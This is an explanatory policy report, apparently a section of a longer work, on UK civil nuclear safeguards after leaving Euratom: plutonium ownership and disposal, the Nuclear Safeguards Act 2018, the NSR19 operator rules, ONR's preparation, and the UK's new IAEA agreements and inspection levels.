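| **Order to deposit surplus plutonium** | Commission can give one | Euratom has no such power | Euratom can still give one |

ONR regulates operators in the UK, according to its *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*, so its job does not depend on who owns a container. The IAEA could select the store for inspection before and after the exit. A supplier country might hold further rights over either container if the plutonium came from its uranium.

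Euratom lost all its powers over the NDA's container. It also lost the routine inspections of the utility's container that would detect a diversion of plutonium to weapons, but it kept a say in the sale of that plutonium. Legal ownership depended on where the plutonium was. Because the utility's container was in the UK, Euratom's title to the plutonium ended when the UK left Euratom, even though the utility was still an EU company under Euratom law.

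In February 2025, the energy minister Michael Shanks announced in *Management of Italian nuclear materials in the UK* that the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority would take ownership of about 1.58 tonnes of plutonium and 700 tonnes of reprocessed uranium from an Italian organisation. All of the material was already in the UK. The Euratom Supply Agency agreed to the deal, more than four years after Euratom's rules ceased to apply in the country.

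Shanks said that the revenue from the transactions would cover the cost of managing the material. The NDA evidently needed compensation for taking it on. Owning plutonium of this kind can therefore be a liability, which may help explain why Euratom could give up its title without asking for money.

### The British stock and its disposal

The UK had 140.9 tonnes of separated civil plutonium on 31 December 2024, unchanged from a year earlier, according to ONR's *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom*. Stores at reprocessing plants held 137.5 tonnes of it. Foreign bodies owned 24.1 tonnes, or 17%. About another 31 tonnes was still in spent reactor fuel.

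IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) identifies the main foreign owners:

| Owner | Separated plutonium in the UK, end of 2024 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| UK | 116.8 |
| Japan | 21.7 |
| Italy | 1.6 |
| Other foreign owners | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **140.9** |

The Italian sale would bring the British share to about 118.4 tonnes and reduce the foreign share to about 22.5 tonnes, without changing the total.

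The special terms in Article 83 applied to no more than about 2.4 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2024, less than 2% of the plutonium in the country. This maximum assumes that every foreign owner other than Japan was in the EU. After the Italian sale, it fell to about 0.8 tonnes. The terms also cover enriched uranium, for which the published totals do not separate EU owners from others.

Japan's plutonium at Sellafield probably never belonged to Euratom, although Euratom had inspected it for years. It came from spent fuel that Japanese utilities had sent to the UK for reprocessing, with the plutonium due to return to Japan, and Article 75 exempts such arrangements from the ownership rules. If Euratom never owned it, most of the foreign plutonium at Sellafield kept the same owner when the UK left Euratom.

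The exit also affected how outside experts classify the British stock. Governments declared about 379 tonnes of plutonium as civilian at the end of 2024, but IPFM counts only 146 tonnes of this as under IAEA or Euratom safeguards. IPFM's wider survey includes France's 99.25 tonnes, because Euratom safeguards them, and all of Japan's plutonium, including the part in the UK. It excludes the UK's own 116.8 tonnes. This exclusion seems too strict, since the IAEA inspects plutonium stores at Sellafield, but the British and French arrangements do differ. A multinational inspectorate that the French government cannot dismiss still inspects French civil plutonium, whereas the UK's routine inspector is now a British public body.

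The government had hoped for many years to turn the British plutonium into reactor fuel, and adopted this as a preliminary policy after a consultation in 2011, while remaining open to alternatives. In January 2025 it chose disposal instead. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Plutonium Disposition Strategy* (2025) commits it to immobilising the UK-owned stock, which means locking the plutonium into a stable solid that would be much harder to use in a weapon. The NDA had compared this with reuse and advised that immobilisation would put the material out of reach sooner and with greater confidence of success. The government expects construction of the main facilities to begin around the end of the decade.

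Work has started on a small part of the stock. In December 2025 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *UK achieves first plutonium milestone* reported that Sellafield had processed the first of about 400 cans of plutonium residue left over from making fuel and other materials. Most of the plutonium is an oxide powder that existing methods cannot process, so engineers will have to develop new technology. The government has allocated £154 million over five years towards this, and the NDA expects the full programme to take many decades.

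The solid product will eventually go into a geological disposal facility, a set of vaults and tunnels up to a kilometre underground. It has no site yet. Cooper (2026) reports in *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* that Lincolnshire County Council has withdrawn from the search, leaving only parts of west Cumbria under consideration. The facility could open in the 2050s and cost between £20 billion and £53 billion in 2017–18 prices.

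If the UK had stayed in Euratom, it would have had to send the Commission general data about its plans for disposing of radioactive waste, and the Commission would have given an opinion on whether those plans could contaminate another member state. The duty to send this data applies regardless of who owns the waste.

The disposal policy does not cover Japan's plutonium. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) reported that 21.7 tonnes of it was still in the UK at the end of 2025. The Commission's general policy is for overseas factories to make such plutonium into fuel for Japanese power stations.

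## The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 and the preparation of a national regulator

Ownership of the nuclear material in the UK changed in a single night, but replacing Euratom's inspectors took years of preparation. Parliament had to give the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) new legal powers, and ministers had to write detailed rules for operators. ONR had to train inspectors and acquire software to keep the national accounts of nuclear material.

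### What the Act does

The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 became law on 26 June 2018. It mainly amends the Energy Act 2013, which limits ONR's work to five purposes. One of these was safeguards, but according to the UK government's explanatory notes, the 2013 Act defined safeguards by reference to Euratom and to IAEA agreements that depended on Euratom membership. Without a new definition, ONR would have had no useful safeguards role after the UK left Euratom.

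The 2018 Act gave ONR three tasks: to ensure that operators comply with British safeguards regulations, to ensure that the UK complies with its international safeguards agreements, and to work on developing future obligations.

The Act contains almost none of the rules that operators follow. It allows the Secretary of State to set them in regulations, after consulting ONR and with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. It lists subjects the regulations may cover, including record-keeping, inspection, imports, exports and the design of facilities. The regulations cannot apply to anything done for defence purposes, so ONR has no more say over the weapons programme than Euratom had.

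Ministers also needed to update three older pieces of legislation, which referred to particular articles of the IAEA agreements that the UK was about to replace. The 2018 Act lets them do so by regulation. Such powers, known as Henry VIII powers, are controversial because they let ministers change an Act of Parliament without a new one. A House of Lords committee wanted this power to expire after two years. The government agreed to a limit of five years, to allow for a transition period.

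Peers secured two other changes. The government had to report to Parliament on safeguards every three months for a year, and "civil activities" had to be defined in the Act itself, not in regulations as ministers had planned. The Act's definition includes electricity generation "for peaceful purposes". Lord Hutton, a Labour peer who chaired the Nuclear Industry Association, asked what other kind of generation there was, and the minister, Lord Henley, replied that he did not know.

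ONR's inspectors can serve an improvement notice on an operator that breaks the safeguards regulations, ordering it to correct the breach. The Act does not let them enforce the regulations with a prohibition notice, which orders an operator to stop an activity. This is probably because prohibition notices are meant for dangerous work.

Ministers repeatedly promised that the new regime would be equivalent to Euratom's in effectiveness and coverage, but the Act does not include this promise. The commitment was only government policy until Article 81 of the Withdrawal Agreement made it an obligation to the EU.

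### The attempt to make the exit wait

On 20 March 2018, Lord Broers, an independent peer, proposed that the government should have to request a delay to the Euratom exit if replacement arrangements were not ready. Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill* (2018), the transcript of that day's Lords debate, shows that supporters of the proposal worried most about treaties. Hutton pointed out that ministers did not control how quickly other countries approved new nuclear trade agreements. He asked what the UK would do if the US government shut down just when Congress needed to consider one.

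Henley answered that British and EU negotiators had agreed the day before on a transition period, which would begin after the UK left Euratom. He said a request to postpone leaving would contradict that plan and be futile. He also argued that an Act of Parliament should not dictate the government's position in a negotiation. The Lords passed the amendment by 265 votes to 194, according to UK Parliament's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill returns to the Lords* (2018).

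The business minister Richard Harrington offered a replacement for the Lords' version when the bill returned to the Commons on 8 May. Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill* (2018), the record of the Commons debate, reports his objections that the Lords' version covered agreements the UK did not need for nuclear trade and treated the UK as a party to agreements that Euratom had concluded on its members' behalf. John Woodcock, the MP for Barrow and Furness, accused him of nit-picking. The Commons adopted Harrington's version, which became section 4 of the Act.

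| | Lords amendment, March 2018 | Section 4 of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| **When the duty applies** | A listed agreement is not "in place" on 1 March 2019 | A listed agreement is unsigned 28 days before exit, and nothing has been arranged to continue Euratom's equivalent |
| **Agreements listed** | IAEA recognition of ONR; a new voluntary offer agreement; agreements with every country whose Euratom agreement the UK had used in the past three years | The two IAEA safeguards agreements; agreements with the US, Canada, Japan and Australia |
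| **What ministers must request** | Suspension of the UK's withdrawal from Euratom | Continuation of the missing Euratom arrangements after withdrawal |

Neither version could oblige the EU to agree, but section 4 was much weaker because it required only a signed treaty, which has no effect until both sides ratify it. Ministers could also avoid making the request if they believed that a continuation would be arranged by exit day, and Harrington told MPs that the planned transition period would meet this test. His version also dropped the IAEA's recognition of ONR, so nothing in the Act made the exit depend on whether the new regulator was ready.

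Peers accepted the replacement on 6 June. Hansard's *Commons Amendment* (2018) records the Labour spokesman Lord Grantchester calling it essentially the amendment the Lords had passed, and Lord Inglewood, a Conservative, comparing it to an insurance policy. Both descriptions were too generous, since the amendment covered a late signature but not a late ratification or an unprepared regulator. By the end of November the UK had signed new agreements with the IAEA, the US, Canada and Australia, and its 1998 agreement with Japan was to remain in force. Section 4 therefore seems to have had no remaining purpose four months before the planned exit.

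### What an operator has to do

The detailed rules are in *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019), usually called NSR19, which ministers made on 7 February 2019. Most of the duties fall on operators, meaning anyone who sets up, runs, closes down or decommissions a facility that handles civil nuclear material. The term covers a university laboratory as well as Sellafield.

An operator first declares the facility's design, or "basic technical characteristics", on a standard questionnaire. Operators of existing facilities had 30 days to do this after the regulations took effect. The operator of a new plant sends preliminary details as soon as it decides to build, the final design at least 200 days before construction starts, and a description of the plant as built at least 200 days before any nuclear material arrives. Early notice gives ONR time to decide where material should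 be measured and what monitoring equipment the plant needs. ONR can then impose "particular safeguard provisions", which are rules for that site alone. They can define the site's material balance areas, for example, or change how often the operator takes stock of its nuclear material.

The operator also writes an accountancy and control plan, which describes how it keeps track of its material. ONR may approve all or part of the plan. The operator can change an unapproved part if it sends ONR a copy, but normally needs written consent to change an approved part. Failing to follow the plan is a criminal offence. However, a particular departure from the plan does not count as a breach if ONR tells the operator in writing that it is unlikely to harm safeguards. The UK government later considered removing this exception but kept it because it could protect operators from enforcement.

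Operators keep two sets of records to support the figures they report. The accounting records show every change in stock, the measurements used for each physical inventory, and any corrections. The operating records show how the operator arrived at those figures, including the calibration of tanks and instruments, estimates of measurement error, and the steps taken to trace any accidental loss. Operators must keep this information for at least five years, and the accounts must be accurate to the gram.

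Some material also carries conditions imposed by the country that supplied it. The operator has to identify this material separately in its reports, using codes published by ONR. The operator can usually mix material under different conditions in the same tank, provided that it records the quantities separately in its accounts.

Every month the operator reports all changes in its stock, and it must send a report even if nothing has changed. Every year it takes a physical inventory and sends ONR a material balance. If an invented plant planned its inventory for 20 June, the sequence would be:

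- **By 30 September of the previous year.** The plant sends ONR an outline of its activities for the coming year, with a provisional date for the inventory.
- **By 11 May.** It tells ONR how it will carry out the inventory, at least 40 days in advance.
- **By 4 July.** It sends a list of everything it found, a material balance, and a report of the changes in stock from 1 to 20 June.
- **By mid-July.** It reports the changes from 21 to 30 June separately.

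The June report is split in two so that the book stock and the measured stock refer to the same day. A reactor uses up uranium and creates plutonium inside sealed fuel, so its operators calculate these changes and report them by the time the spent fuel leaves the reactor area.

An operator must send a special report, without waiting for the monthly one, as soon as it believes that an unusual incident may have caused a loss or gain of material, or that a change in containment has made unauthorised removal possible. It would have to send one if it suspected a leak like the one at Thorp.

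Operators must also notify ONR of larger imports and exports. ONR must receive the notice at least seven days before the operator packs material for export, or four days before it unpacks an import. The threshold is one "effective kilogram", either in a single consignment or in total trade with one country over 12 months. This unit gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. For plutonium, it is the same as an ordinary kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 625 kg of uranium at 4% counts as one effective kilogram (625 × 0.04²).

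| Material | Weight that counts as one effective kilogram |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 1.2 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4% | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Thorium, or uranium depleted to 0.5% or less | 20 tonnes |

Finally, the operator must accept inspection. ONR can examine its records, measure the material independently, watch staff take samples, obtain duplicate samples, check the calibration of instruments, and attach seals. It can also require the operator to install monitoring equipment, and anyone who makes that equipment give misleading information commits an offence. The regulations do not set a minimum number of inspections, so ONR's own policy and staffing determine how closely it checks a site.

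An operator that wants to move material out of civil use must give ONR 14 days' notice and obtain its written consent. ONR publicly reports these withdrawals every year. Breaking the main duties in NSR19 can lead to an unlimited fine or up to two years in prison.

### The lighter regime for small holders

Universities, hospitals and small laboratories may hold nuclear material without posing much risk. A facility with less than one effective kilogram can apply for a lighter regime, unless it is a reactor, a fuel plant, a separate store or one of a few other specified types. ONR has 60 days to decide, and it considers the holder's circumstances as well as the quantity, because even a small amount of plutonium could be sensitive.

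A successful applicant does not have to follow the standard reporting timetable or give advance notice of imports and exports. It must still take an annual inventory, but has 30 days instead of 15 to report the result, and it must report changes in stock in the form and at the intervals ONR specifies. NSR19 still requires it to write a control plan, although its accounting system need only be proportionate to the facility.

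Schools objected to being included in the regulations drafted by the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). BEIS received complaints that the draft would burden science teaching, although Euratom had taken no interest in schools. BEIS's *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations Consultation* (2018), the government's response to 28 submissions, announced an exemption for schools and sixth-form colleges with no more than 0.01 effective kilograms of low-grade material. This generous limit allows a school to hold up to 100 kg of natural uranium.

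Hospitals asked for similar treatment, but BEIS refused because their materials and activities varied too much. Many would have to apply for the lighter regime instead. Although the law was meant to reproduce Euratom's coverage, it therefore imposed new paperwork on some holders that Euratom had left alone.

### What came from Euratom and what was new

Until the exit, British operators followed Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005, which applied directly in the UK. NSR19 repealed it but kept much of its content. According to *Nuclear Safeguards* (2018), BEIS's consultation on the draft regulations, the forms and the information they required broadly matched the European ones to reduce disruption for operators. Many of the definitions also came from the 2005 regulation or from the UK's agreement with the IAEA.

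The European Commission had issued site-specific rules to some operators under that regulation. One respondent wanted the government to reissue all of them before the exit. BEIS scrapped them instead, because old Commission decisions might have prevented ONR from running a regime that met international requirements. ONR could write new ones where it saw a need.

NSR19 also made British operators liable to prosecution, whereas the Commission's most severe sanction had been to take away a company's material. Respondents were about evenly divided on whether the proposed offences were proportionate. BEIS kept the possibility of prison but specified which parts of each regulation could lead to prosecution, concentrating on information that the UK needed for its international obligations. It expected ONR to begin with advice and warnings and to prosecute only in the most serious cases.

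Operators also had to report heavy water, deuterium and nuclear-grade graphite, which are not nuclear material, if they had arrived under certain trade agreements. Operators sent these reports to the Secretary of State instead of ONR.

The main addition was the accountancy and control plan, which the 2005 regulation did not require. BEIS based even this on a 2009 recommendation from the European Commission. British operators accepted the idea but warned that large sites would need considerable time to write their plans.

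The plans suited ONR's usual approach, which its *Corporate Plan 2018/19* describes as "goal-setting", with an emphasis on clear safety and security outcomes. Under an outcome-based rule, the regulator sets the result it wants, such as accounts that would reveal a loss of nuclear material, and the operator explains how its own procedures will achieve it. An enrichment plant and a waste store can then use different methods, whereas a purely prescriptive rule would specify which form every operator must complete and when.

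Viscount Trenchard, a Conservative peer, had argued for a change of this kind in March 2018. Drawing on a former nuclear executive's views, he said Euratom concentrated too much on complicated verification and that IAEA requirements on operators' processes and controls were more robust. He thought an independent British regime would be an advantage of leaving. Some respondents to the consultation also questioned whether the government should start from Euratom's prescriptive approach.

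NSR19 adopted the outcome-based approach only in part. Its control plans and its requirement for proportionate accounting systems leave room for judgement, but it kept the standard forms and fixed deadlines. This was probably sensible for a new regulator. A late report is easy to identify, but judging whether a plan suits a particular plant takes experienced inspectors, and in 2018 ONR did not have enough of them.

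### The race to be ready

ONR already employed 384 technical specialists, including nuclear inspectors, but Euratom had done most of the safeguards work. The Institute for Government, a think tank, reported that ONR would need another 20 inspectors to run a regime similar to Euratom's, and that training a new inspector took five years. The original timetable allowed only two years between notice and exit, so ONR could not have trained a beginner in time. It could look for experienced people abroad, but the end of free movement might make that harder. Lord Teverson, the Liberal Democrat who had opposed the Euratom notice in 2017, said that other countries would compete for the inspectors once they had qualified.

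ONR also needed software for tracking nuclear material. Under NSR19 it would have to process reports from every British operator, as Euratom's system had done, and pass the required information to the IAEA.

According to Hutton, ONR had told MPs by March 2018 that it would probably be unable to carry out all its new responsibilities a year later. Viscount Hanworth, a Labour peer, predicted a "threadbare organisation". In May, Sky News obtained an internal ONR risk register. World Nuclear News' *UK's post-Brexit nuclear plans face scrutiny* (2018) lists the register's "red risks" as the software, the recruitment and training of inspectors, funding, and access to the necessary equipment. In Prospect's *Government mishandling of Euratom highlighted by Sky News*, the trade union's Sue Ferns blamed the decision to leave Euratom, which she called totally unnecessary.

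Organisations keep risk registers so that managers can deal with problems early, and a red entry ten months before a deadline may lead to more money or staff. The leak therefore did not prove that ONR would fail, but the entries covered nearly everything ONR needed to do the job. Teverson told peers in June that ONR had only just commissioned the software and that training was slow. Henley replied that the government had increased ONR's funding and that ONR was recruiting and training a large number of inspectors.

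By then the government had dropped its original aim of matching Euratom as soon as the UK left. It now planned for ONR to meet international standards first and build up to Euratom's level over time. Teverson described this as a concession.

Under the fallback, operators would have kept their accounts and sent their reports, and the IAEA would have received the information and access that the UK had promised, but ONR would have done less checking of its own than Euratom had. The same regulations could support either level of checking because they gave ONR the power to inspect without setting how often it had to. The main difference was the number of trained inspectors.

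The government would not accept meeting only the international standard as a permanent arrangement. It had considered such a regime in 2017, but BEIS rejected it because it would not be equivalent to Euratom's. The IAEA chose only some British facilities for inspection, so relying on the fallback for a long time could have left the others with much less outside scrutiny than before.

Ministers grew more confident during 2018. In July, the UK government's *UK nuclear safeguards on track for EU exit* (2018) announced that the UK was on course to meet its international commitments. In November, BEIS reported good progress with inspectors and software and expected ONR to meet international standards by 29 March 2019. However, the government's estimate of ONR's set-up costs had risen from £12 million to about £28 million since the summer, and respondents to the consultation were still asking whether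 ONR would be ready. ONR's outgoing chair wrote in the foreword to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2018/19* that ONR had developed a new safeguards capability.

### The effect of the later date

If the UK had left without a withdrawal agreement on 29 March 2019, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) would have taken charge of safeguards seven weeks after ministers made the regulations. British and EU negotiators had agreed in March 2018 on a transition lasting until the end of 2020, but ONR could not rely on it until the whole Withdrawal Agreement took effect. It therefore had to prepare for two starting dates, with a different standard for each. Postponing the UK's legal exit to January 2020 prolonged this uncertainty but did not change when the transition would end.

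The transition gave ONR 21 more months, from March 2019 to December 2020, before it had to take over from Euratom. An inspector who joined in early 2018 would have had nearly three years' experience at the handover instead of about one. The Institute for Government considered five years necessary, so ONR must have depended partly on people who already had relevant experience.

The extra time also raised the standard that ONR had to meet at the start. BEIS had intended the lower standard only as a fallback for an exit without an agreement. With the transition in place, the government expected ONR to match Euratom's standard by December 2020. Nobody can now test the assurance that ONR would have met the lower standard in March 2019.

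The delay removed a planned gap between the two parts of NSR19. The July 2018 draft would have given operators a year after the main rules took effect before they needed a control plan. When operators asked for enough time to write their plans, BEIS set 1 January 2021 as the start date for the control plan rules, which would have been 21 months after the main rules if the UK had left in March 2019. Instead, the main rules began at 23:00 on 31 December 2020 and the control plan rules began an hour later. Operators had known the date for about two years, but in January 2021 they had to send ONR their opening inventories, design declarations and control plans within the same 30 days.

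## The new agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency

ONR could inspect British sites, but other countries also wanted assurance from outside the UK. The IAEA could provide some of that assurance, but its right to inspect rested on a 1978 agreement to which Euratom was a party. On 7 June 2018 the UK and the IAEA signed a replacement safeguards agreement and a replacement Additional Protocol in Vienna. The new safeguards agreement took effect at 23:00 on 31 December 2020. According to the IAEA, the old one ended at the same moment, so its right to inspect continued without a gap.

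The government also needed the new agreement for trade. Davenport, in *UK Passes Safeguards Bill*, called it critical for reaching new nuclear cooperation agreements and cited a House of Lords warning that failure to secure one would have "severe consequences for the UK's energy security".

### What the UK accepts

In Article 1 of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2018), which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/951, the UK accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in facilities within the country, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". These safeguards are meant to let the IAEA verify that this material is withdrawn from civil activities only as the agreement allows.

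That exception makes the British promise much weaker than the one a country without nuclear weapons gives. The UK can withdraw material from the civil sector, or delete a whole facility from the list it gives the IAEA, only for national security reasons. It must give advance notice, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period and gives the IAEA no veto.

If the government wanted to move 5 kg of plutonium from a civil store to defence use, the operator would need ONR's consent and the UK would have to notify the IAEA before the move. If an IAEA inspector later found 5 kg missing from the store, this would be a breach only if the UK had failed to give notice.

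The UK can reduce the new agreement's coverage, subject to one limit. The agreement suspends IAEA safeguards in the UK under other agreements, but the material it covers must always be at least equivalent, in amount and composition, to what those agreements would have covered.

If the IAEA could not verify that material at a facility it inspects was still in civil use, its Board of Governors could call on the UK to put this right. If the UK refused, the Board could report the matter under the IAEA's statute, a process that leads to the UN Security Council, where the UK has a veto. Either side can end the agreement on six months' notice if, after consultation, it decides the agreement can no longer serve its purpose.

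### How the IAEA chooses what to inspect

The IAEA selects facilities for routine inspection from the British list and can change its selection. The UK can object to an individual inspector, and can ask for consultations if it thinks the IAEA is concentrating too heavily on one facility. It cannot remove a facility from the selection just because inspections are inconvenient.

The UK still sends accounting reports and design information for facilities the IAEA does not select. Inspectors can also make ad hoc visits to listed facilities, for example to check the opening inventory or to identify material before export. Only the selected facilities receive routine inspections, in which the IAEA compares reports with records and verifies the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material.

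The agreement caps the annual inspection effort at each selected facility. For a plant that handles plutonium, other than a reactor or a sealed store, the ceiling in person-days is

30 × √E

where E is the stock or the annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. An invented plant with 10,000 kg of plutonium would have a ceiling of 3,000 person-days a year (30 × √10,000). The square root means that a plant with four times as much plutonium has only twice the ceiling. For a reactor or a sealed store, where inspectors mostly count items and check seals, the ceiling is a sixth of a person-year, or 50 days.

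These ceilings seem to have little effect in the UK. The agreement requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed to be effective, and to concentrate on material from which a state could readily make weapons. The IAEA also has to pay its own inspectors. It has therefore been selective. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (2001), it had chosen to inspect two spent fuel storage areas and two nuclear material stores at Sellafield, including the plutonium store at the Thorp reprocessing plant. Its effort there fell from about 290 person-days in 1994 to about 190 in 2000.

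### What changed from the 1978 agreement

The UK's basic promise and the IAEA's right of selection are the same in both agreements. Sudakovova found that the main amendments in 2018 removed Euratom and a protocol on how its inspectors would work with the IAEA's. The table shows the consequences.

| | 1978 agreement (INFCIRC/263) | 2018 agreement (INFCIRC/951) |
|---|---|---|
| **Parties** | UK, Euratom, IAEA | UK, IAEA |
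| **Material on offer** | All civil material, with national security exclusions | The same |
| **Who reports to the IAEA** | Euratom | The UK, through ONR |
| **Whose findings the IAEA verifies** | Euratom's | The UK's |
| **Conduct of IAEA inspections** | Alongside Euratom, by observing its inspectors where possible | Independent of Euratom; British officials may accompany the inspectors |
| **Who receives notice of withdrawals** | Euratom and the IAEA | The IAEA |
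| **Tribunal for disputes** | Five arbitrators | Three arbitrators |

The French text of the former protocol, in the IAEA's *Accord en date du 6 septembre 1976 entre le Royaume-Uni de Grande-Bretagne* (1978), required Euratom to tell the IAEA in advance what Euratom's inspectors would examine, so that the IAEA could decide whether to attend. Euratom gave the IAEA its working papers for the inspections that IAEA staff attended and its reports on the other inspections it made under the agreement. IAEA inspectors could take their own measurements if watching Euratom's was not enough.

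Before withdrawal, the IAEA received Euratom's reports on inspections that the IAEA had not attended. The 2018 agreement requires the UK to send accounting reports, and special reports if material may be missing, but does not require it to send inspection reports from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Even if ONR sent these voluntarily, they would come from the inspected country's own regulator rather than an international body.

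The new Additional Protocol differs even less from its predecessor. Sudakovova found that the negotiators had deleted the references to Euratom and an annex on how Euratom and the UK would share the work, but had not changed the lists of manufacturing activities and exports that the UK must declare. The protocol aims to help the IAEA detect undeclared work in states without nuclear weapons and to make inspections at the selected British facilities more effective or efficient. It does not authorise a search for secret British weapons work, which would make little sense in a country with an acknowledged arsenal.

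Even so, the British protocol goes further than those of China and Russia, which have no provision for "complementary access", according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website. These are visits by which the IAEA follows up declarations under the protocol, and ONR publishes guidance on them for operators. IAEA inspectors made 149 such visits worldwide in 2019, sometimes at two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*.

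### The fall in outside inspection

The IAEA kept its safeguards rights, but the UK lost the inspectorate that had done most of the inspection work. Ministers told MPs that Euratom's effort in the UK had risen from slightly under 2,000 person-days in 1989 to just over 3,000 in 1996 (Hansard, 1997). Its inspectors were present almost continually at Sellafield and at Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland. The IAEA spent between about 400 and 670 person-days a year, so Euratom's effort in 1996 was at least four times as large.

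By 2014 Euratom's effort had fallen to about 1,000 person-days. The figures for the IAEA since the exit come from ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2022*, *2023* and *2024*, and its report for 2025.

| Year | Inspectorate | Inspections | Person-days | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Euratom | Not given | Just over 3,000 | Civil facilities across the UK |
| 2014 | Euratom | About 220 | About 1,000 | More than 100 facilities and other holders |
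| 2022 | IAEA | 25 | Not given | Three facilities on two sites |
| 2023 | IAEA | 26 | Not given | Four facilities on two sites |
| 2024 | IAEA | 37 | Not given | Four facilities on two sites |
| 2025 | IAEA | 31 | Not given | Four facilities on two sites |

The two sites are almost certainly Sellafield and Capenhurst, since ONR discusses IAEA safeguards at both. ONR itself made 20 on-site inspections in 2025. Including these, the total was 51, less than a quarter of Euratom's total in 2014.

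This comparison overstates the loss somewhat. Sellafield stopped reprocessing spent fuel in 2022, so Euratom would probably have needed fewer visits by now. Euratom's total also included some joint visits with the IAEA, which continue as IAEA inspections. Because an inspection can last one day or several, nobody can compare the effort properly without person-day figures for the recent years.

ONR reported in 2022 that the IAEA had installed new safeguards equipment at British sites and so needed fewer inspections. By 2023 the equipment at one facility had let the IAEA switch to random inspections. An operator who cannot predict the next inspection has to keep the accounts in order all the time, so a few random inspections can deter as well as many scheduled ones. The number of IAEA inspections nevertheless rose by 11 the following year.

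None of these qualifications applies to the facilities that the IAEA has not selected, which Euratom had also inspected. International inspectors now make routine visits to four facilities, and British inspectors carry out the routine inspections at the rest.

The IAEA would have struggled to replace Euratom's inspections in the UK. Its inspectors spent just over 13,000 days in the field worldwide in 2019, according to World Nuclear News. Matching Euratom's 2014 effort in the UK would have required about 1,000 more days, an increase of nearly 8%, to inspect a country that already had nuclear weapons.

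### Whether outside assurance is weaker

There are good reasons not to worry much about the change. The UK has a separate stock of plutonium for weapons, so it has little need to take from the civil stores. If the government did want civil plutonium for defence, it could withdraw it openly by giving notice, whereas a secret diversion would risk a scandal.

The IAEA has also continued to focus on the most sensitive material, whose undeclared loss would matter far more than a loss at a university laboratory. Separated plutonium needs no further enrichment before use in a weapon, and an enrichment plant could in principle produce weapons-grade uranium.

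ONR may also be as good as Euratom at detecting theft of nuclear material. A national accounting system exists partly to detect diversion by operators, individuals or groups, and the British government has good reason to want ONR to find it. ONR can also share information with its own safety and security inspectors, who regulate the same sites. The IAEA has been content with ONR's cooperation so far. ONR (2022) reported that it had enabled every planned IAEA activity in the new regime's first year despite the pandemic, and its later reports record no significant complaints about its handling of inspections.

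These arguments are strongest when the concern is theft. But safeguards are also meant to detect whether the state itself is diverting material, and ONR is poorly placed to reassure other countries about that. The UK government wrote in 2017 that a "fundamental principle" of international safeguards was verification by international inspectorates independent of the country. ONR does not meet that description, however well it does its job. British public bodies own most of the plutonium at Sellafield, operate the site and carry out the routine inspections.

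Before withdrawal, the European Commission could issue a binding decision against a British company, as it did after the Thorp leak. The IAEA deals with the government, so it would have to rely on ministers or the Office for Nuclear Regulation to correct an operator.

In 2022 French nuclear authorities reviewed the UK's accounting system and, according to ONR, found its legal framework comprehensive and coherent. Such a review can reassure foreign governments about how the system works, but it cannot replace regular visits to check whether the plutonium is still there.

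The IAEA's formal conclusion about the UK covers only some of the country's civil facilities. For 2019, the agency concluded that material under safeguards in "selected facilities" in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had either remained in peaceful use or been withdrawn as the states' agreements allowed. Euratom's inspectors covered the UK's other civil facilities until the UK left, and no outside body has routinely verified the material there since.

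The change has also weakened the UK's example to other countries. The UK made its voluntary offer in response to complaints about unequal inspection, and leaving Euratom has made inspection less equal. A Spanish power station must still accept inspections by both Euratom and the IAEA, whereas a British one that the IAEA has not selected is routinely inspected only by ONR. British operators still have to keep accounts, file reports and admit inspectors, so their commercial advantage is probably small.

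The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *The changing landscape of non-proliferation and the EU* (2019) predicted that the exit would mean a "downscaling" of safeguards in the UK, but still favoured a full exit over keeping the UK in Euratom after it left the EU.

On balance, outside inspection now provides less assurance that the UK is not diverting nuclear material, although the risk of diversion has probably hardly changed. The loss matters less in practice because the UK already has nuclear weapons. If a country without them replaced a multinational inspectorate with its own regulator, its neighbours would have much more cause for concern, unless the IAEA inspected all its material.

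The UK can also end the remaining outside inspections, those by the IAEA, more easily than it could end Euratom's. As a Euratom member, it could stop Euratom's inspections of its civil material only by leaving the organisation, which required two years' notice. It can end its agreement with the IAEA with only six months' notice. In practice, its nuclear trading partners would object strongly, so the UK has a commercial reason to keep the inspectors.

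### Records that do not match the reports

In 2023 the IAEA asked ONR to help it understand differences between the records held at Capenhurst and the accounting reports ONR had sent it. ONR explained that the British regulations and the IAEA agreement have different reporting requirements, so figures can change when ONR converts domestic reports into the IAEA's format.

Rounding during conversion can create a discrepancy even when no material is missing. British operators must keep accounts accurate to the gram, but the IAEA agreement uses kilograms for natural and depleted uranium. A hypothetical plant with three 10.4 kg batches of depleted uranium would record 31.2 kg in its own accounts, but rounding each batch to the nearest kilogram would give a reported total of 30 kg. ONR has not said whether rounding is part of the problem at Capenhurst, or how large the differences are.

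Even a harmless mismatch between a site's reports and its records causes trouble for inspectors, who check on routine inspections that the two agree. If they regularly differ because of the format, inspectors must explain each difference before they can rule out an error or a concealed loss. The volume of data makes this harder. ONR sent the IAEA about 200,000 lines of accounting data in 2023 and about 500,000 in 2025.

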